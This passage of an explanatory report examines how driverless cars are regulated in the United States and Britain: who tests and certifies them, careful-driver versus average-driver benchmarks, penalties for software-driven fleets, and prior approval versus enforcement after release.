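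If the written scores predicted the incidents, an authority could license such systems cheaply, and the problem found in the British study would seem limited to early models. If only the trials with the public predicted them, the examination would have to include people, which would cost much more. If none of the scores predicted them, passing would only justify letting a system begin under supervision, and the authority would then have to rely on the system's record.

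## Who sets the standard, who tests and who answers for failure

Even if researchers find a test that predicts how a machine will perform in service, governments will still have to decide who may require the test, who grades it, and who is responsible when a machine that passed it hurts someone. In the United States, one agency handles most of these responsibilities for aviation, while federal and state governments share them for cars. Neither level of government has to check whether a driverless car can drive.

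### A vehicle that is also its driver

NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write the traffic laws. In a driverless taxi, the vehicle's equipment does the driving, so the state has no driver to examine. NHTSA has standards for brakes, lamps and crash protection, but none for how a vehicle behaves in traffic.

Suppose a driverless taxi breaks a state traffic law by passing a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Its brakes meet the federal standard, because they would have stopped the car if the software had applied them, and no licensed driver has made a mistake. Nobody was required to check beforehand that the taxi would obey the traffic law.

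States can fill the gap with permits. Federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, but no federal standard covers driving behaviour. If NHTSA wrote one, it could displace much of what the states now require. This gives makers who dislike following many sets of rules a reason to want a federal standard, and states that want strict rules a reason to fear a weak one.

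Oversight of driverless lorries is divided further. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a separate federal agency regulates how commercial vehicles operate, and it answers to a different House committee from the one that oversees vehicle design.

### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and Google's car had no such person. The following February, NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the software as the driver, reasoning that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

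This was of limited help to Google. The brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA replied that it could not remove that requirement by interpretation, even for a car driven by software. It would have to amend the standard, which means publishing a proposal and considering public comments. Other rules require warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that "visible" could mean visible to the software, but it had no test for this, so it could not conclude that the car complied. Until the rules changed, Google could apply for an exemption by showing that its car was equally safe.

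The letter also applied only to the design Google had described, and NHTSA could revoke it. In it, NHTSA settled how to read some equipment rules but did not find that the software drove well or make anyone answerable for the software's traffic offences. Anthony Foxx, then transport secretary, called the interpretation significant but said that makers still had to prove that their cars met federal standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

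NHTSA took a decade to propose some of the amendments. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In October it proposed removing the need for manual turn signals and beam switches, and setting standards for optional cyan lamps that show other road users a car is driving itself (Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026)).

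### American rules in December 2026

Congress has not passed a national law on driverless cars. The main bill of 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require makers to write a safety case. A state could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose maker had developed a case that complied with the Act, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. If the maker could decide for itself whether its case complied, it could prevent a state ban by writing a document that nobody else had approved.

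A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her name and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The parent committee later passed a car safety bill without major provisions on autonomous vehicles, as Holland & Knight reported in June.

Rules for driverless lorries had broader support. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that included them, according to Office of Rep. Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). The full House never voted on the bill. In early December, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) expected Congress to extend the existing highway law and leave the rest to the new Congress in January, which may start from scratch.

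NHTSA has gone further without Congress. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them, and that it aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency is also paying for a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to gather data for a performance standard, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

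This would bring something like a driving test into federal law, but makers would mark the tests of their own vehicles. Morrison wants makers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, which suits a system in which they certify their own products. The law also requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, which makes it hard to use the secret or frequently changed scenarios that Cummings's approach would require. NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing a range for each scenario, such as a gap of 10 to 40 metres, and choosing cases within it when it tests cars from dealers.

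Until the rules change, exemptions are the closest thing to prior approval in American car law. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, to deploy up to 2,500 purpose-built robotaxis a year for two years, under federal oversight. Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin without going through this process, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to the blog Techdirt. Both companies' cars raise the question of whether they need an exemption because they lack ordinary manual controls. Waymo has avoided the question by keeping the steering wheel and pedals in its cars. But whether a car has these controls shows very little about how well its software drives.

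State rules differ widely. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reports that more than half of the states have laws on autonomous vehicles. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service, and a second state agency must approve paid rides. Texas long required little more than insurance and recording equipment. A 2025 law added a state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles, which a company obtains largely by declaring that it meets the conditions.

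Other places have yet to decide. In November 2026 a Washington, D.C., council committee rejected a permit bill in a 3–3 vote, even though its sponsor had added a limit of 200 vehicles per company. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George said the city could not be "a guinea pig", according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. A bill in Ohio would set statewide rules before the first driverless cars arrive.

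### Why aircraft, cars and medical devices differ

*A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) argues that regulators will treat a self-driving car as a car and diagnostic software as a medical device, so we should not expect one set of rules for all autonomous systems. The reason is that replacing an established system is costly even when a better one exists. Social scientists call this path dependence, and the QWERTY keyboard is the usual example.

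Borson and Xu compare regimes by asking who regulates, what kind of rule they use, and how they enforce it. The table applies these questions to the United States.

| | Aircraft | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates the product | FAA | NHTSA | FDA |
| Who licenses the person | FAA | The states | The states |
| Typical rule | Broad safety goals and technical requirements, with detailed guidance | A specific feature or test result | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, more for riskier devices |
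| Check before release | FAA approves the design | The maker certifies its own car | FDA reviews most riskier devices |
| How autonomy enters | Special conditions added to aircraft rules | Exemptions, amended standards and state permits | Existing reviews for new kinds of device |

Borson and Xu write at one point that private auditors certify American cars. NHTSA's letter contradicts this and confirms that makers certify their own.

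Regulators can turn the same safety goal into different engineering requirements. Suppose the goal is for a machine to respond safely when it loses contact with its remote operator. Borson and Xu expect the FAA to ask a drone maker to choose a response in advance, such as flying home, and prove during certification that it works. For cars, the federal government might instead require particular sensors or limit where the automation can operate, and leave the maker to certify compliance. A company that builds software for both would need different evidence for each.

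A similar gap could open in medicine, where, as in driving, a federal agency reviews the product and the states license the professional. Software that renews prescriptions therefore raises the same problem as a driverless taxi, and Utah dealt with it through a state trial. Aviation has less of this problem because the FAA regulates both aircraft and pilots, so it can move a duty from the pilot to the aircraft without asking another government.

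Since 2022, regulators have mostly kept to their existing approaches, but the FAA's August 2025 proposal for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight is an exception. Makers would declare that a drone meets accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. This would move the FAA, which is known for requiring prior approval, towards the self-certification system that US carmakers use. Britain, by contrast, has moved its car rules towards prior approval.

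### The British system

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a new authorisation to ordinary vehicle approval. The government must find that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, without anyone watching the road, before the law treats it as self-driving. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety in Great Britain.

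Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the maker or the software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet its obligations. If nobody in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator is responsible for tasks such as monitoring the journey and dealing with breakdowns.

A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities pursue the company. The user must still be fit to drive, have insurance, and make sure that children wear seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity lasts for a set transition period and then normally ends, so the law depends on giving people enough time to respond.

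Victims have a separate route to compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and they do not have to find a flaw in the software first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no record to judge yet. The system is clearer than American law about who answers for a mistake. Whether it keeps bad software off the road will depend on the tests and on how strictly officials interpret "careful and competent".

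### The average driver and the careful driver

Suppose that careful people drive 90% of the miles in a city and have one injury crash per million miles. Drunk, distracted or reckless people drive the other 10% and have 11. The average is

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 11) = 2 crashes per million miles.

A robotaxi with 1.5 crashes per million miles crashes 25% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than careful drivers. An authority could reasonably approve it under the first benchmark and reject it under the second. The robotaxi would reduce crashes if it replaced drivers at random, but increase them if it replaced only careful drivers.

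In the United States, 29% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, which gives a rough idea of the gap between average and sober drivers. If drinking caused all of those crashes and drunk drivers covered very few miles, sober drivers would have a fatal crash rate about 29% below average. A car with only the 10% improvement Cummings said she would accept would then be safer than the average driver but not the sober one. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet either benchmark unless careful drivers are more than five times safer than average.

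Mistakes also count differently under the two benchmarks. An average combines all crashes, so a fleet can offset a weakness in one situation by doing very well in others. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and that the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. These failures barely affect its crash rate. But a careful and competent driver stops for a school bus every time, and a court would not excuse a driver for failing to stop just because the rest of their record was excellent.

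Under British law, a person commits careless driving if, on a particular occasion, they drive less well than would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Applying this standard to a machine doesn't require crash statistics, so it is useful before release. But reviewers still have to agree on what a careful driver would have done.

A human standard can also be too easy for a machine. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers nearly 21 metres before braking, so even a careful driver hits the pedestrian. Software that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 16 metres. If that software failed to brake and hit the pedestrian, it could still meet the standard of a careful human driver, even though it would have avoided the crash had it worked properly.

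The British Act combines the benchmarks, which deals with some of these problems. The careful-driver benchmark sets a minimum for individual decisions, while the national result shows whether the technology helps overall. Neither requires a machine to use its faster reactions. An authority could add that requirement by comparing a failed response with what the maker promised in its safety case.

### Penalties for software

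Governments punish drivers and professionals partly to change their behaviour and partly to remove dangerous people from the work. Fines and prison cannot deter a program, so penalties have to reach the company behind it.

| Measure | Applied to a person | Applied to a company's software |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The person who broke the rule pays | The company pays, and may treat small fines as a cost |
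| Penalty points | Count against one driver | Need a rate per mile, because a fleet drives so far |
| Retraining | Improves one person | Can correct every copy, but may introduce new faults |
| Restriction | Limits one driver's hours or passengers | Limits the fleet's size, speed or area |
| Suspension | Stops one person | Can stop a whole city's service |
| Prison | Possible for serious offences | Possible only for people, such as managers who hide safety data |

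Penalty points show why an authority can't simply copy the system it uses for human drivers. Waymo's fleet covers about four million miles a week, roughly what 300 Americans drive in a year. If an ordinary driver gets one point every ten years, an equally law-abiding fleet would get about 30 points a week. California can suspend a driver who gets four points in a year, and the fleet would reach that limit on the first day. If the authority counted points separately for each car, the company might never reach the limit, even though every car ran the same software.

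Police have had trouble applying traffic law to a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. The company must send the notice to the state's motor vehicle department, which controls its permits. The law treats a violation as evidence about the whole fleet, which makes sense because the company's other cars might make the same turn.

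Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences. Ohio's bill would make the vehicle's owner responsible, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. Ohio's approach works when a robotaxi company owns the fleet, but it is less fair to someone who buys a driverless car, because that person can't inspect or correct the software.

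Withdrawing permission to operate is the strongest measure, and California has used it in steps. In August 2023 the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. In October, after another dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The suspension damaged the company far more than any fine it received. But an authority may hesitate to suspend a service that thousands of people use every day, so it also needs smaller measures.

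An individual may still take most of the blame. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can be blamed in this way. The British Act covers people higher up in the company by making it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier sentences if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

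Aviation may also move from individual to company responsibility. In 2022, as Borson and Xu describe, the FAA required every drone to have a remote pilot who was responsible for the flight and could take over. The 2025 proposal would instead make the operating company responsible for flights beyond the operator's sight, and the FAA could act against the company's permission to fly. This would avoid blaming a low-paid supervisor for a software fault. But a supervisor with no certificate to lose may find it harder to refuse an employer's unsafe instruction.

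To get compensation from a human driver who ran a red light and hit them, a victim usually has to show that the driver was careless. If software was driving, the victim may have to prove that the product was defective, which can require engineers, internal records and a safer alternative design. Someone with a $30,000 injury will not find a lawyer willing to spend $200,000 on experts. Mike Maillis, a lawyer who supports the Ohio bill, told News 5 Cleveland that the bill should make owners or manufacturers automatically responsible for injuries.

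Makers can object that automatic liability would make them pay for crashes they could not have avoided, such as when a speeding driver hits a stopped taxi. Koopman and the law professor William Widen suggest a compromise in which a court would hold the maker responsible if the "computer driver" drove less carefully than a person should. That would extend NHTSA's idea of software as the driver from equipment rules to negligence. A victim could use a video of the crash as evidence, without inspecting the code.

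### Approval before release or enforcement after it

Makers object to prior approval mainly because it takes time. NHTSA told Google that rule-making can be too slow to be the first response to fast-changing technology, and the brake pedal example supports this. If a car is safer than the drivers it replaces, every month of delay leaves more people exposed to human mistakes. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the House subcommittee, made this argument for the SELF DRIVE Act, saying that human error is responsible for most crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). But machines also make errors, so this alone doesn't show that they will crash less. The crash data from Waymo's fleet are much better evidence, but only for Waymo.

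Safety advocates reply that the public should not have to trust a company's opinion of its own product. In a March letter, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, asked for rigorous oversight instead of "unverified assurances from industry". The Center for Auto Safety told Congress in January that carmakers have typically charged extra for life-saving technology until regulators required it (Brooks (2026)). The center also strongly objected to the federal authority the SELF DRIVE Act would assert. Advocates can also argue that a recall comes too late for the people whose injuries revealed the fault.

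A rough calculation shows what each side needs to prove. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.7 for its cars. A fleet as good as Waymo's, driving four million miles a week, would prevent about 650 injury crashes in a year. A fleet of the same size that was twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 790 extra. Suppose prior approval takes a year and always catches the dangerous fleet, and let p be the chance that a new fleet is as good as Waymo's. Releasing it at once breaks even when

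650p = 790(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.55.

This assumes that the dangerous fleet runs for the whole year. If regulators stopped it after five weeks, it would cause only about 76 extra crashes, and immediate release would break even at a p of about 0.1. The makers' case therefore depends heavily on how quickly regulators can detect and stop a dangerous fleet. A staged release would improve the odds further. The calculation also assumes that robotaxis replace human driving mile for mile, ignores differences between injuries and deaths, and treats harm to a bystander who never agreed to the trial like any other harm.

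The record on how quickly failures are found and fixed is mixed. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. Officials found the fault quickly because the buses carried cameras, but several of the cases happened after the company had updated the software to fix it. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). San Francisco's fire chief had reported the same problem three years earlier.

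An independent panel could help settle the dispute over whether robotaxis should need approval before release by examining every recall and judging whether a reasonable test would have exposed the fault beforehand. Recalls involving school buses, roadworks and fire engines would support the advocates of approval, because all three appear in ordinary driving manuals and an examiner could stage them on a test track. A fault that appeared only in a rare combination of circumstances would support the makers' view that approval adds delay without much protection. The panel would also have to count the delays and faults in places that require approval first, since regulators can miss dangers too. The FAA certified the 737 MAX before it carried any passengers but missed the danger of MCAS.

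Comparing countries would also help. Germany and China require approval before a driverless car enters service, while most American states require much less. Once fleets in each country have driven enough miles, researchers could compare their injury rates and how long a car waits for release once it is ready. They would have to allow for differences in roads, weather and reporting, and American companies would first have to publish their mileage.

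At the D.C. vote, council members who opposed the bill also cited the loss of driving jobs, an objection that neither lower injury rates nor a stricter safety test would answer. Ibrahim (2026), in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, reports that concessions to unions did not change the result.
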